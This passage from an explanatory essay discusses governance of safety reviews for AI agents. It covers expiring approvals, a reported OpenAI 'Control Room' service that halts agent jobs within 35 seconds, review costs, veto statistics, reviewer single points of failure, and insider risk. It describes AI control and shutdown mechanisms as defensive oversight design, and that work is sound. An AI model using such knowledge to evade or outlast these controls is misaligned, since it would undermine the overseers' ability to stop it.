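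The three approvers sign a different statement, in which they accept the remaining risk and take responsibility for that judgment. They approve version 1 for two projects and three months. The approval ends early if the agent or any safeguard changes, if a shift has more than thirty flags, or if anyone refutes a registered assumption that the decision still relies on.

An expiry date has no effect if nobody notices it, but OpenAI has a system that could enforce one. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software that runs the model checks with a central service before producing an answer, and refuses if someone has stopped the job. The job stops at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene, and if the service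 fails, all requests stop until it works again. The invented company could connect its approval to a similar service, so that the agent stops the day its approval lapses. Managers would feel pressure to renew on time, and the company would have to prevent renewal from becoming automatic.

### What such a review costs

The review in the illustration takes about six weeks: two for reading, one for the register, two for repairs and new tests, and one for dissent and the decision. Because the approval lasts only three months, staff would have to start the next review about halfway through that period. A new model could arrive even sooner. thezvi notes that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A six-week review would have been too slow for that pace. OpenAI says its new requirements slow model releases but give it more confidence when it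 goes ahead. A company can shorten later reviews by rechecking only what a change affects, though a new model may require rechecking nearly everything.

Vetoes also cause delay. Suppose that each approver blocks one in ten sound systems and six in ten unsound ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Approvers with a veto | Sound systems blocked | Unsound systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
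| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.2% |

Going from one approver to three prevents many bad approvals. With seven, the company blocks more than half of its sound systems, though it can revise and resubmit them. Real approvers often rely on the same briefing, so they will miss some of the same flaws, and extra vetoes will protect the company less than the table suggests. This is a reason, under thezvi's proposal, to choose approvers with different sources of information, such as an engineer who works with the agent every day, and to worry less about how many there are.

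A veto without reasons is especially damaging because the team doesn't know what to fix and nobody can tell a serious doubt from office rivalry. But strictly requiring reasons would silence people like the alignment researcher, whose unease might turn out to be justified. As a compromise, the invented company lets her request more testing based on her unease alone. Each request takes ten person-days, and a reviewer could abuse the process to stall a project, so the company might limit each reviewer to one.

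The integrating reviewer can also become a single point of failure. If she misses 30 percent of the flaws that arise between parts, the other reviewers may not notice, since most of them never see both sides of a contract. If her deputy also checks half the contracts, the share missed would fall to about 20 percent, assuming the deputy is equally good and the two miss flaws independently. Checking all of them would reduce it to 9 percent but take about twice as much of the deputy's time. The two also should not report to the same manager, who might pressure both.

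The integrating reviewer also knows more about the agent's weaknesses than almost anyone else, which makes her notes valuable to an attacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's stored banking data. Companies usually reduce this risk by giving each reviewer only the files she needs, but an integrating reviewer needs files from every part of the system. The company can still log what she opens, have her read the most sensitive documents in a secure room, and vet her as carefully as it vets its own staff.
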